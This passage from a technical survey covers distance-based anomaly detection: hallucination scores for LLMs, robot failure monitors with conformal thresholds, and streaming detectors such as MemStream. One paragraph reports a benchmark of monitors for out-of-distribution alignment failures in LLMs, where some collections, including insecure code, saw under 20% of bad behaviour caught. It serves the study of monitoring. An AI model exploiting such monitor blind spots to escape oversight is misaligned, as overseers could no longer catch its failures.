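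Their full method trains a linear regression to predict answer quality from the token distances at every layer and the probability of the whole answer. It needs example answers with quality scores, so it is no longer an alarm built only from normal data. For Llama, the prediction-rejection ratios were:

| Task | Answer probability alone | Regression, trained on the same task | Regression, trained on other tasks |
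|---|---|---|---|
| Chat summaries (SamSum) | 0.218 | 0.408 | 0.314 |
| Medical questions (MedQUAD) | 0.356 | 0.575 | 0.304 |
| Questions inviting common errors (TruthfulQA) | 0.277 | 0.353 | 0.122 |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 0.582 | 0.542 | 0.598 |
| Multiple-choice exams (MMLU) | 0.405 | 0.816 | 0.681 |

The regression usually outperforms probability when its training examples come from the same task. The advantage is unreliable on new tasks, and on TruthfulQA the ratio falls to less than half that of probability alone. The method adds only 5% to 8% to the time needed for an answer, while methods that compare several sampled answers add at least 315%.

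A broader comparison found little value in the plain distances. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, tested 46 scores on 12 combinations of four datasets and three models. Mahalanobis distance and relative Mahalanobis distance were each among the five worst scores in 10 of the combinations. Answer probability was a strong baseline and required little computation, although no score was reliable across all combinations. On one combination, counting the tokens in the answer worked best.

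Agnimo and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that a false answer comes from the same model as a true one and need not look unusual in its features. If a model gives the wrong year for a treaty, the sentence may differ from the correct one by a single token. The three models were from the Llama 2 generation and had at most 13 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the strongest current models.

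Distance is more clearly related to errors when the task is narrow and the training set is known. In *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances*, Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens (2026) trained models to tell C and C++ code with a security flaw from the repaired version. They measured the distance from each test snippet to its nearest neighbour in the training set, using features from CodeBERT, a small model pretrained on code. CodeBERT's accuracy was 83.4% on the closest tenth of the snippets and 47.9% on the farthest tenth, where guessing would give 50%.

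Distance is a weak signal of error for individual snippets. It ranked CodeBERT's errors above its correct answers with an AUROC of 0.593, and the AUROC for a separate model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, was 0.556. Still, distance revealed a drop in Qwen's accuracy that its confidence barely reflected. Accuracy fell from 68.0% on the closest snippets to 53.9% on the farthest, while average confidence fell only from about 0.81 to 0.78.

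Code with flaws disclosed in 2024, later than the training examples, lay farthest from them on average, yet CodeBERT classified it more accurately (57.4%) than the closer code from unfamiliar projects (51.7%). Ievtushenko and colleagues found that repaired code from unfamiliar projects tended to lie nearer the flawed training examples than the repaired ones, which would explain many of the false alarms on that code.

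Distance can also supplement a guard model, which is trained to recognize unsafe text. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026), adding both Mahalanobis distance and perplexity to a guard model raised the average share of bad behaviour caught by 7 percentage points. Distance helped most on the collections that lay farthest from the guard model's usual range of safe and unsafe text. On some collections, including one of insecure code, every method caught less than 20% of the bad behaviour.

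### Choosing a reference set for a model trained on the web

The BBC summarizer had an obvious reference set, the articles used to train it for summarization. A general-purpose model may be trained on a large part of the public web and then on other data in several further stages. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) notes that such breadth makes the distinction between familiar and unfamiliar text less clear. Hofmann and colleagues add that with several stages, it is unclear which distribution should count as the training distribution.

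The training data are also often secret. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of text that models reproduce from their training data, could search OLMo's public training corpus. Llama 2's corpus is unavailable, so the study used a different public corpus instead. Its Llama 2 results therefore concern text that is not confirmed to be in that model's training data.

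Even with full access, a sample small enough to search would miss most subjects. Suppose a model was trained on a billion documents, 5,000 of them about a rare disease, and the reference set is a random sample of 10,000. On average, such a sample would include 0.05 documents about the disease, so there is a 95% chance that it contains none. A question about the disease could then lie far from the reference set even though the model was trained on thousands of documents about it.

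Researchers therefore choose a sample to suit the purpose. Vazhentsev and colleagues use the model's own good answers, partly because a model can perform badly even on subjects in its training data. On MedQUAD and TruthfulQA, leaving out the bad answers raised the prediction-rejection ratio of the token distances by 0.2 to 0.3. *Trust The Typical* (2026) uses acceptable requests and treats anything unlike them as suspect, including harmless off-topic requests.

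When the reference set is a chosen sample, an alarm means that a text is unlike that sample, but the text may still be familiar to the model. If a bank's assistant has a reference set of customers' questions about accounts, a request for a poem will probably score high even though the model can write poems well. The bank may want that alarm to enforce a rule about what the assistant is for, but the score doesn't estimate how good the poem would be.

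Text that looks new to an operator may be in the model's training data word for word. *Gaperon* (2025) reports that 24% of the MMLU exam questions appear exactly in the training data of OLMo-2, compared with 1% for the first OLMo. An exam question would lie far from the bank's reference set whether or not the model had been trained on it.

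## Robots that stop when the scene is unfamiliar

A robot's action changes what its cameras record next, so one error can lead to another. Many robot controllers learn by imitation. People demonstrate a task, often by remote control, and a neural network learns to predict what they did in each situation. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large controller of this kind that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. *SAFE* (2025), a study of failure detection, gives success rates for these models of up to 80–90% on tasks from their training and 30–60% on new ones.

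### How a small error grows

Suppose the gripper came down centred on the handle in every demonstration of picking up a cup, but the controller brings it down a centimetre to the left and knocks the cup over. No demonstration started with a cup on its side, so the next movement is likely to be wrong too.

If a controller makes a mistake at one step in 1,000 and can recover at once, a run of 100 steps contains 0.1 wrong steps on average. If the first mistake makes every later step wrong, the average rises to 4.9. Doubling the run to 200 steps nearly quadruples that average, to 18.8.

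Real controllers fall between these extremes, partly because some demonstrations include recoveries. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested a two-armed robot that folds towels. When a person pulled the towel out of place after the first fold, the robot sometimes still finished folding it. Its demonstrations had included some recoveries of this kind.

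### Scoring each step against the demonstrations

A runtime monitor scores the robot's situation at every step and raises an alarm when the score is too high. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, describe one that uses only distance from the demonstrations. The controller plans a short sequence of movements at a time, and its last layer holds one feature vector for each planned movement. After training, the monitor passes the demonstrations through the controller once and calculates a mean μ_s and a covariance Σ_s for each position s in the plan. While the robot works, it computes

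score = the largest value, over all positions s, of (f_s − μ_s)ᵀ Σ_s⁻¹ (f_s − μ_s)

where f_s is the current feature vector at position s. This is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the section on image classifiers, with positions in the plan instead of classes. Taking the largest value means that one strange planned movement is enough to raise the alarm, much as one strange patch is enough for PatchCore.

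Many VLAs build each plan from random noise, so the same scene can produce different features. The monitor avoids this by always using the same noise sample to calculate the features. The monitor and a second check on the robot's plans together add only 1 to 3 milliseconds to each planning step.

### One threshold for a whole run

A monitor that checks the robot repeatedly can raise a false alarm at every check. With a 5% false-alarm rate at each of 40 independent steps, 87% of successful runs would set off at least one alarm. Conformal calibration therefore treats a whole run as one example. In the simplest version, an engineer collects successful runs that the monitor has not used before, records the highest score in each, and chooses a threshold from these values, as with the held-out temperatures. The false-alarm rate then applies to the whole run.

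*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes this approach as simple but conservative. A single threshold has to be high enough for the most variable part of the task, which makes it too high for the rest. Xu and colleagues use a threshold that changes over time:

1. Split the successful calibration runs into two groups.
2. From the first group, calculate the mean score μ_t at each step t and a width s_t, which is larger where successful runs differ more.
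3. For each run in the second group, find the largest value of (score − μ_t) / s_t over all steps.
4. Choose h so that a share 1 − α of these values are no higher than h, where α is the acceptable false-alarm rate. The threshold at step t is μ_t + h s_t.

Suppose the mean score is 2 while the arm moves through free space and 5 while it grasps, with widths of 0.5 and 2, and h is 1.5. The thresholds are then 2.75 and 8. A score of 4 in free space raises an alarm, whereas a constant threshold of 8 would miss it.

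The guarantee is that a new successful run sets off an alarm at any step with probability at most α.

### What a new scene does to the guarantee

As with the temperatures, the guarantee assumes exchangeability. Because each run counts as one example, neighbouring steps within it can resemble each other, but the runs must be exchangeable. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists reasons later runs can differ from earlier ones, including changes in the environment or operator behaviour, hardware wear and sensor drift.

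A new scene can raise the scores of both successful and failed runs without changing the threshold. Xu and colleagues trained a robot to wipe up spills with white and grey towels, then gave it a green one. With one type of controller, it still succeeded in 76% of 50 runs. They also gave the towel-folding robot a crumpled towel and placed an unfamiliar blue spatula beside it. The robot succeeded in 58% of 50 runs. When they used thresholds from the original scenes, most of the scores they tested became less accurate, and some flagged nearly every successful run as a failure.

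Some of those alarms may have been reasonable, because many of the successful runs in the changed scenes were slow or jerky. Recalibrating on successful runs from the new scene helped, but the robot must complete several of those runs before it has a reliable alarm. In simulation, the original thresholds still worked well with the camera 10 centimetres higher.

In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) checked whether false-alarm targets were met in 14 simulated experiments. On familiar tasks, the simple method based on each run's highest score met its target in 57% to 71% of the experiments. The theory allows these misses because it guarantees the target on average over possible calibration sets. On new tasks, the method met its target in at most 21% of the experiments.

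Their own method also calibrates on failed runs, so it can limit missed failures as well as false alarms. On new tasks, it met the false-alarm target in 40% to 86% of the experiments in which it found a usable threshold. It found no usable threshold in 4 to 7 of the 14 experiments, depending on the target. In those cases, an engineer learns before deployment that the monitor can't meet the requested rates.

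### Distance compared with learned failure predictors

*SAFE* trains a small network to predict failure from a VLA's features, using both successful and failed runs. The researchers compared it with several distances in simulation and on a Franka arm, a common research robot. The distance scores in this comparison also use failures:

score = (distance to features from successful runs) − (distance to features from failed runs)

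They therefore measure resemblance to known failures as well as novelty. Podolinsky and colleagues use similar scores, but they count only alarms that come no later than the failure. They average the share of failures caught in time over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. Random alarms at the start of runs would score 0.2.

In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran a simpler test, where the detectors had to tell simulated runs with disturbed camera images from normal ones. The table compares a distance score with a learned predictor in each study. The distance score is the distance to the nearest neighbours, measured by angle, for *SAFE* and the Mahalanobis distance for the others. The learned predictor is a *SAFE* network in the first two rows and Podolinsky and colleagues' own predictor in the rest.

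| Test | Distance: familiar tasks, new tasks | Learned predictor: familiar tasks, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| *SAFE*, AUROC, average of four simulated settings | 0.813, 0.739 | 0.814, 0.780 |
| Bhardwaj and colleagues, AUROC, six simulated tasks | 0.775, 0.719 | 0.904, 0.917 |
| Podolinsky and colleagues, early detection, new skills in simulation | 0.712, 0.159 | 0.678, 0.390 |
| Podolinsky and colleagues, early detection, eight tasks on a real robot | 0.430, 0.196 | 0.476, 0.258 |

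Distance is competitive on familiar tasks in three of the four rows, but it is less reliable on new ones. When the new tasks required a skill missing from training, such as stacking, Mahalanobis distance did worse than random alarms. A likely reason is that a new skill moves the features far from both the successful and the failed runs, so the difference between the two distances means little. The learned predictor did better, but on the real robot's new tasks it was only slightly better than random alarms.

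The results behind the *SAFE* averages also vary widely between settings. In two of the four simulated settings, a distance score slightly beat both versions of the learned predictor on new tasks. In another, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.528, close to random guessing, while the learned predictor reached 0.848. On the real robot arm, with 13 tasks, one version of the learned predictor did best and the other did about as well as neighbour distance.

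A learned predictor also needs suitable calibration data. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) added runs with extra objects and reworded instructions to *SAFE*'s training and calibration data. On a real robot arm controlled by a VLA called π0, the added data raised the average F1 score from 0.41 to 0.54. A rule that labels every run a failure would have scored 0.73, so the improved alarm was still of doubtful use in this test. With a related model, π0-FAST, F1 rose from 0.75 to 0.81, which beat that rule.

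### Scores that need no failed runs

Xu and colleagues compared scores fitted only to successful data. One groups the features from demonstrations into 64 clusters and measures the distance to the nearest cluster centre. The most consistent score uses a network that learns to turn familiar observations into Gaussian noise. The score for a new observation is the squared length of the resulting noise vector, which is also a distance from a centre, but in a learned space.

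The learned score was among the three most accurate in 11 of 16 simulated comparisons, while the cluster distance was among them in only 3. The gap was narrower on the real robot, where the learned score was in the top three in 9 of 12 comparisons and the cluster distance in 7. The learned score's alarms there came, on average, well before a successful run would have finished.

Bhardwaj and colleagues measure progress instead of novelty. They fitted a linear formula to a VLA's features to estimate what fraction of a task's time remains. The anomaly score is

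(estimated fraction remaining) − (1 − t/T)

where t is the time so far and T is the usual duration. If a task usually takes 100 steps and the estimate at step 60 is 0.7 instead of the expected 0.4, the score is 0.3. On new tasks, this score had an AUROC of 0.851 for whole runs, better than Mahalanobis distance at 0.719 but below the best learned predictor at 0.917.

Seligmann and colleagues compared their distance score with the second check in their monitor, which measures how much each plan disagrees with the previous one. They tested two VLAs on six real tasks, with about 80 runs for each combination of VLA and task. Across the 12 combinations, AUC-PR averaged 0.82 for distance and 0.89 for disagreement. An alarm that responds to either score averaged 0.86 and was more consistent across tasks than distance alone.

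Distance often gave earlier warnings than disagreement. On a kitchen task with one VLA, both scores separated failures from successes perfectly, but the average alarm came 20% of the way through the run for distance and 25% for disagreement, counting missed failures as alarms at the end of the run. Distance was also better at catching robots that kept repeating the same action, while disagreement was better at catching jerky movements.

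### Harmless novelty and familiar failures

The green towel is an example of harmless novelty. A new tablecloth would be another, since it changes much of the camera image but usually not how the robot should pick up a cup. Stopping for such changes wastes time, and operators who see many of these alarms may start ignoring them.

A monitor can also make the opposite error and raise no alarm when the robot fails in a familiar scene. Bhardwaj and colleagues told a simulated robot to put a pear on a plate, then changed the instruction to name another fruit in the same scene. In all 10 runs, the robot still reached for the pear. The progress estimate was almost the same under both instructions, so a monitor based on it could report normal progress towards the wrong goal. Seligmann and colleagues likewise warn that their monitor can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction.

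In household tasks, robots commonly fail in ways that a distance score may miss. In *Body and Soul*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 193 failed runs of a VLA in simulated kitchens. They estimate that 24% of its failures involved the wrong target and 19% involved losing track of the steps. In one failure, the robot turned the front-left knob of a stove instead of the one for the rear-left burner. That movement may closely resemble a demonstration of turning a knob, so its distance score would probably not be high.

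### Failure or unfamiliarity as the target

Guérin and colleagues argue that a monitor should detect a model's errors rather than unfamiliar inputs. To support this view, they also simulated a perfect novelty detector for image classifiers, one that rejects every unfamiliar image and accepts every familiar one. Even when all the unfamiliar images belonged to new classes, the detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in at least half of the tests.

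The argument is stronger for robots because a vision-language-action model (VLA) often completes a new task, whereas a classifier can never give the right label for a new class. If a VLA succeeds at 30% to 60% of new tasks, an alarm that stops the robot on every unfamiliar task would also prevent those successes.

Nobody can collect every kind of failure in advance, which is the practical objection to training a predictor on failures. Xu and colleagues watched one controller try to put a square nut on a peg. The nut slipped out of the gripper early or late, landed at various angles, or never left the table. A predictor trained on some of these failures may miss the others. Collecting failures is also expensive and sometimes dangerous. *SAFE*'s real-robot test alone used 390 failed runs.

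These positions are compatible, because designers can train a monitor on successes alone and still judge it by the failures it catches. Guérin and colleagues fit their monitors without examples of errors, and Xu and colleagues evaluate theirs on failed runs. Researchers still disagree about how much failure data helps when it is available. Predictors trained with failures did better in most comparisons on new tasks. But Bhardwaj and colleagues also tested kinds of image disturbance that were missing from the predictors' training. There, the progress score, which had trained on no disturbed runs, reached an AUROC of 0.960, compared with 0.894 for the better *SAFE* network.

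### Evidence that stepping in helps

There is little evidence that acting on a distance alarm makes robots more successful or safer. Most of these studies measure only whether the alarm is right. Podolinsky and colleagues show examples in which a correction after an alarm kept a run from failing, but they do not measure how often such corrections work.

The best evidence that intervention can help comes from a different kind of alarm. Shen and colleagues used a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, to detect stalled progress or a wrong target. When it detected a problem, the model first reworded the instruction and, if that failed, briefly took control of the arm. Over 200 simulated scenes, the success rate rose from 57.5% to 70.5%. Intervention led to success in 37 of the 85 runs that would have failed, but caused failure in 11 of the 115 that would have succeeded.

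Whether such a supervisor helps depends on how good the controller already is:

success with supervision = b r + (1 − b) s

Here b is the controller's success rate without supervision, r is the share of its successes that remain successes under supervision, and s is the share of its failures that supervision turns into successes. In this experiment, r was 0.904 and s was 0.435. False alarms matter more as robots improve. If these rates stayed the same for a controller that succeeds 95% of the time without supervision, supervision would lower its success rate to 88%.

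After a correct alarm, the robot still needs a useful response. In a separate check of Shen and colleagues' system, 22 of 35 failed attempts at a skill still missed their goal after the system intervened. They also cite a study that predicted failures early but found that none of four interventions reliably improved success. Results are better when the robot has suitable recovery skills. *Recova* (2026) reports that enabling such skills raised average success from 77.5% to 87.5% on tasks such as stacking rings and packing pencils.

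A robot can also ask a person for help. In *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* (2026), a rubbish-collecting robot that asked for help when it recognized a failure got further than a fully autonomous version, which often repeated the same action. In *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025), however, an operator needed 3 to 10 seconds to take control after the robot stopped. If the robot can safely hold still, this only delays the task, but it is too long if something is already slipping from the gripper.

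## MemStream, a streaming detector that renews its stored examples

A robot monitor compares every new scene with the same demonstrations, so a permanent switch to green towels could cause false alarms until somebody collects new examples. A streaming detector tries to avoid this by updating its reference set as data arrive. *Streaming Anomaly Detection* (Bhatia, 2022) describes the constraints on such detectors in areas like network intrusion and financial fraud. The detector must score each record as soon as it arrives, because a late alarm gives the damage more time to spread. Memory is limited and the stream keeps growing, so the detector processes each record once and can keep only a small selection. What counts as normal also changes over time, which is called concept drift.

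Bhatia, Jain and colleagues (2022) propose MemStream, a nearest-neighbour detector for these conditions. Each record is a row of numbers describing, for example, a network connection.

### How MemStream scores and stores a record

Before the stream begins, MemStream needs a small sample of normal records to train a denoising autoencoder. In this network, an encoder turns a record into a feature vector, and a decoder is trained to rebuild the record from that vector. During training, MemStream adds random noise to the encoder's input, which helps the network learn regularities in the data instead of copying its input. After training, MemStream uses only the encoder. The sample's feature vectors fill the memory, which serves as the reference set and has room for N entries.

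For each new record, MemStream does the following:

1. It rescales the columns using a stored mean and standard deviation, then encodes the record as a feature vector z.
2. It finds the K entries in memory closest to z. The distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the vectors. Call these distances R_1 to R_K, from smallest to largest.
3. It computes the anomaly score, a weighted average of the K distances:

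score = (R_1 + γR_2 + … + γ^(K−1) R_K) / (1 + γ + … + γ^(K−1))

4. If the score is below an update threshold β, z replaces the oldest entry in the memory, and MemStream updates the stored mean and standard deviation.
5. It outputs the score.

The update threshold β only controls what enters the memory. The operator sets the threshold for raising an alarm separately.

The discount γ, between 0 and 1, controls how much the farther neighbours count. Suppose K = 3 and the distances are 1, 4 and 7. With γ = 0, the score is 1, the plain nearest-neighbour distance. With γ = 1, it is 4, the average of all three. With γ = 0.5, it is (1 + 2 + 1.75)/1.75, or about 2.7.

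The encoder usually outputs a feature vector with twice as many numbers as the record has columns. Bhatia and colleagues prove that if the vector had fewer numbers than columns, some small changes to a record would leave it unchanged, so no score based on it could detect them. A longer vector means such undetectable changes are no longer inevitable, although the network may still allow some.

### A sudden shift in a stream of ten records

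Bhatia and colleagues illustrate the problem of drift with ten records of three columns each. The first five are between 2.6 and 8.6 apart. Then the values jump, and record 6 is (183.75, 132.03, 9.86). Its closest earlier record is record 2, (6.72, 4.55, 3.49), at a distance of 177.03 + 127.48 + 6.37 = 310.88.

What happens next depends on β. The table gives the scores for a memory that starts with records 1 to 5, using one neighbour and, for simplicity, the raw values instead of feature vectors:

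| Record | Values | Score with β = 50 | Score with β = 320 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 183.75, 132.03, 9.86 | 310.88 | 310.88 |
| 7 | 146.47, 128.49, 16.52 | 276.72 | 47.48 |
| 8 | 197.96, 97.16, 15.05 | 295.41 | 54.27 |
| 9 | 192.50, 89.95, 12.46 | 280.15 | 15.26 |
| 10 | 158.32, 10.37, 15.76 | 169.69 | 117.06 |

With β = 320, record 6 enters the memory, and record 7 then has a neighbour only 47.48 away. By the end, the memory holds only records 6 to 10, and the detector has adapted. With β = 50, record 6 stays out, so record 7 is still far from everything stored and stays out too. The memory never changes, and every later record of this kind gets a high score.

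The higher threshold is better if record 6 marks a new normal, such as a server that has taken on more users. But if record 6 is the start of an attack, the lower threshold is better, because with the higher one the detector would soon treat the attack as normal. The numbers could be identical in both cases, so we can't tell from distance which threshold is right.

The same thing can happen on real data. On KDD99, a large, widely used collection of network connections, MemStream's AUROC was 0.980 with β = 1. With β = 0.1 or less, it was 0.938, the same as when the memory never changed.

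### How much to remember

A larger memory is more likely to contain something close to a new record that is normal, so it causes fewer false alarms. But it also keeps old records for longer, and an anomaly may resemble what used to be normal. If a machine room is normally at 18 degrees in winter and 26 in summer, a reading of 18 in July may mean that the cooling is stuck on, but a detector that still stores January's readings would give that reading a score of zero.

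Bhatia and colleagues derive an upper limit on the memory size from this argument. They assume that normal records have a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ in each of d columns, and that its mean moves away by at least α with each new record. The memory should then hold fewer than

2σ√(d(1 + ε)) / α

records, where ε is a safety margin between 0 and 1. In words, the limit is proportional to the spread of the data divided by the speed of drift.

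The proof uses the fact that most records lie within a ball of radius σ√(d(1 + ε)) around the current mean. Once the mean has moved by more than the ball's diameter, the old and new balls no longer overlap. The probability that an old record lies inside the old ball and a new one lies outside it is then at least 1 − 2exp(−dε²/8).

With 100 columns, σ = 1, α = 0.1 and ε = 0.5, the limit is about 245 records and the probability is at least 91%. Doubling the speed of the drift would halve the limit. With fewer than six columns, the formula gives a negative minimum probability for every allowed ε, so it guarantees nothing.

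The limit is hard to apply because an operator rarely knows the speed of drift. Bhatia and colleagues chose their memory sizes by trying several. The limit is also a count of all records in the stream, but the memory stores only those that score below β. If half the records score below β, 245 entries cover about 490 records.

Cycles in the data also set a minimum memory size. Recognizing a daily pattern in readings taken once a minute takes more than 1,440 entries. If the data also drift quickly, the upper limit may be below this minimum, in which case no memory size will meet both requirements.

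The tests support the trade-off on one dataset but not on another. On KDD99, AUROC was 0.950 with 128 entries, 0.980 with 256, 0.946 with 512 and 0.811 with 1,024. On NSL-KDD, a version of KDD99 without the duplicate records, AUROC rose from 0.670 with 16 entries to 0.976 with 2,048 and 0.991 with 16,384, the largest size tested and about an eighth of the whole stream. The NSL-KDD results therefore give no evidence that the detector needed to discard old entries. But the training sample was always the same size as the memory, so some of the gain may have come from a better-trained encoder.

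### Tests against 11 other streaming detectors

Bhatia and colleagues compared MemStream with 11 other streaming detectors on 12 datasets, all but one of them real. MemStream had the highest AUROC on nine. The table gives four of its wins and all three of its losses, along with the settings it used:

| Dataset | MemStream | Best other detector | Memory size | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDD99 (network connections) | 0.980 | 0.957 (xStream) | 256 | 1 |
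| NSL-KDD (network connections) | 0.978 | 0.845 (half-space trees) | 2,048 | 0.1 |
| UNSW-NB15 (network connections) | 0.972 | 0.860 (MStream) | 2,048 | 0.1 |
| ForestCover (terrain) | 0.952 | 0.902 (extended isolation forest) | 2,048 | 0.0001 |
| Satimage-2 (satellite images) | 0.991 | 0.996 (xStream) | 256 | 10 |
| Cardio (fetal heart rate) | 0.884 | 0.986 (MStream) | 64 | 1 |
| Ionosphere (radar signals) | 0.821 | 0.928 (DILOF) | 4 | 0.001 |

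MemStream lost most clearly on the small tables, Cardio with 1,831 rows and Ionosphere with 351. DILOF, which won on Ionosphere, is a streaming version of the local outlier factor. On NSL-KDD, MemStream also had the highest AUC-PR, 0.959 compared with DILOF's 0.822, and it took 55 seconds while DILOF took 260.

These comparisons favour MemStream because Bhatia and colleagues searched for its best memory size and update threshold on each dataset, while the other detectors used settings suggested by their own developers. The chosen values of β range from 0.0001 to 10. Comparing settings by AUROC requires labelled anomalies, which an operator of a new stream usually lacks. The KDD99 result is sensitive to β, which suggests that a poor guess could make detection much worse.

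Bhatia and colleagues also set γ to 0 in all the main results, so the score was the distance to the nearest stored example and farther neighbours did not count. On KDD99, raising γ to 0.25 lowered AUROC from 0.980 to 0.939. This may be because counting farther neighbours raises every score, so fewer records fall below the update threshold and the memory adapts less.

The encoder mattered more than the updates. On KDD99, comparing the rescaled records directly, without an encoder, gave an AUROC of 0.822. With the encoder but no updates, AUROC was 0.938, and updates raised it to 0.980. It fell to 0.946 when MemStream removed a random entry or the least recently used one instead of the oldest.

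About 80% of the records in KDD99 are attacks, so Bhatia and colleagues followed earlier work in treating attacks as normal and ordinary connections as anomalies. MemStream's AUROC of 0.980 on this dataset therefore measures how well it finds ordinary traffic in a stream of attacks, which is the reverse of what a security team needs.

### MemStream in later comparisons

Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2026) retested MemStream in *Catching Every Ripple* and got very similar results, 0.979 on KDD99 and 0.988 on NSL-KDD. But some of its competitors did much better than before. Kitsune, a group of small autoencoders, rose from 0.525 and 0.659 in the original comparison to 0.982 and 0.947, slightly ahead of MemStream on KDD99. A traditional nearest-neighbour detector scored 0.946 and 0.897. MemStream's large lead in 2022 therefore depended partly on how its competitors were set up.

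Zhu and colleagues also used INSECTS, a set of optical sensor recordings of flying insects whose behaviour changes with temperature. MemStream's AUROC was 0.753 when the temperature changed abruptly but only 0.348 when it changed in small steps, which is worse than guessing. An isolation forest scored 0.632 on the same data. MemStream may have scored so low because the normal records drifted beyond β and the memory stopped updating, as in the toy stream with β = 50. Current normal records could then be farther from the memory than many of the anomalies.

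On four artificial streams made from small images, where the classes that counted as normal kept changing, MemStream scored between 0.472 and 0.523. Zhu and colleagues' detector, DyMETER, scored between 0.728 and 0.906. DyMETER uses the error an autoencoder makes when rebuilding a record, rather than the record's distance to stored examples. A second network adjusts the autoencoder for records that look unfamiliar.

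MemStream's encoder normally stays fixed, so if the data drifts for a long time, the encoder can receive records unlike any it was trained on. Bhatia and colleagues found that retraining it at regular intervals greatly improved AUROC on a stream of about a million network connections and took little extra time.

### When an anomaly enters the memory

An anomaly in the reference set lowers the scores of similar anomalies, as the spurious temperature of 30 did. In a detector that updates itself, those similar anomalies can then score low enough to enter the memory, where they replace normal records and make further anomalies look normal.

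MemStream has two defences. The update threshold keeps out records that lie far from the memory, and a discount γ above 0 makes the score depend on more than one neighbour. Suppose one anomaly has entered the memory and an identical one arrives. The new anomaly is at distance 0 from the stored one and 90 from each of the next two nearest entries. With K = 3, it scores 0 if γ = 0, but 60 if γ = 1.

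To test these defences, Bhatia and colleagues placed one labelled anomaly in the memory at the start of NSL-KDD and used three neighbours. The table gives the AUROC for each setting:

| Update threshold | γ = 0 | γ = 0.25 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β too high | 0.771 | 0.828 | 0.848 | 0.888 |
| Suitable β | 0.933 | 0.966 | 0.967 | 0.965 |

When β was too high, averaging the three neighbours raised AUROC from 0.771 to 0.888. A suitable β did better by itself, reaching 0.933 with γ = 0. The main results also used γ = 0, so their only protection was the update threshold.

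The test used a single planted anomaly, which is mild contamination. If the memory holds three identical anomalies and K = 3, a fourth scores 0 whatever the discount. The same happens with the group of identical faults in a table.

The update threshold also can't keep a slowly developing fault out of the memory. If a pump bearing warms by a tenth of a degree a day, each reading is close to recent ones, so the readings enter the memory and the detector adapts to the fault. A fixed reference set from the pump's first month would eventually reveal the fault, but would also cause false alarms if the weather became warmer.

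### Three other ways to follow a stream

*Distance-based outlier queries in data streams* (Angiulli and Fassetti, 2010) describes STORM, which measures distance directly. STORM applies Knorr and Ng's rule to the W most recent records, so a record is an outlier if it has fewer than k neighbours within a radius R. Because the window moves, a record's classification can change. In one of the paper's examples, with W = 7 and k = 3, a record has four neighbours when it arrives but none five steps later, because the stream has moved to lower values. A record with at least k neighbours that arrived after it remains an inlier until it leaves the window, because those neighbours leave later. STORM has no update threshold, so it can't keep new normal data out of its reference set, but every anomaly also stays in that set until W newer records have arrived. Bhatia and colleagues set R to 0.1 on every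 dataset, which may partly explain why STORM's AUROC was 0.914 on KDD99 but only 0.504 on NSL-KDD.

*Fast Anomaly Detection for Streaming Data*, by Tan, Ting and Liu, describes half-space trees, which detect anomalies by counting records instead of measuring distance. Each tree divides the space of possible records into boxes by repeatedly cutting it in half along randomly chosen columns. The trees need no data to choose these cuts, so they never need rebuilding. They count how many records from a recent window fall into each box, and a new record is unusual if it lands in boxes with low counts. When a new window is full, its counts replace the old ones. This takes little time and a fixed amount of memory, but two records in empty boxes can get the same score even if one is much farther from the normal data. Two almost identical records can also fall on opposite sides of a cut, which is one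 reason to combine many trees.

*Robust Random Cut Forest Based Anomaly Detection on Streams* (Guha, Mishra and colleagues, 2016) describes random cut forests, which use distance indirectly. Their trees cut a sample of records at random values until each record is alone, and they favour columns with a wide range. The cuts often fall in large gaps. For temperatures of 20, 21, 22, 23, 24 and 30, the first cut has a 60% chance of separating 30 from the rest, because the gap between 24 and 30 covers 6 of the 10 degrees. A record's score reflects how much its presence changes the tree. As *Anomaly scoring* explains, the calculation moves up the tree from the record, at each step dividing the number of records in the neighbouring branch by the number in the record's own branch. The score is the highest ratio. In a tree of 256 records, a record isolated by the first cut scores 255. If the first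 cut isolates five identical faults, each scores 251/5, or about 50, so a small group still stands out. As the stream continues, the tree adds new records and deletes old ones.

### A newer detector that replaces spheres

*IDK-S* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) updates in another way. It keeps a window of recent records, picks a few of them at random as centres, and draws a sphere around each centre with a radius equal to the distance to the nearest other centre. Spheres are therefore small where the data are dense and large where they are sparse, which makes some allowance for local density, as the local outlier factor does. A new record belongs to the sphere of its closest centre if it lies inside that sphere. Its normality score is the share of the window's records that belong to the same sphere, or zero if it belongs to none.

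Suppose the window contains the temperatures 20 to 24, and the centres are 20, 21 and 24, with radii of 1, 1 and 3. A reading of 23.4 belongs to the sphere around 24, along with the stored readings 23 and 24, so it scores 2/5. A reading of 30 is 6 away from the closest centre and outside every sphere, so it scores 0. The detector averages the scores over 100 random sets of centres. When records leave the window, it replaces only the spheres whose centres have left. On data without drift, this was about 25 times as fast as rebuilding every sphere, and the average AUROC was 0.877, compared with 0.879 for rebuilding.

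IDK-S averaged an AUROC of 0.876 over 13 datasets. Its best competitor, a streaming isolation forest, averaged 0.853, and MemStream averaged 0.841. Eleven of these datasets were in random order and so had no drift. On a version of INSECTS with five abrupt temperature changes, IDK-S scored 0.783 and MemStream 0.665.

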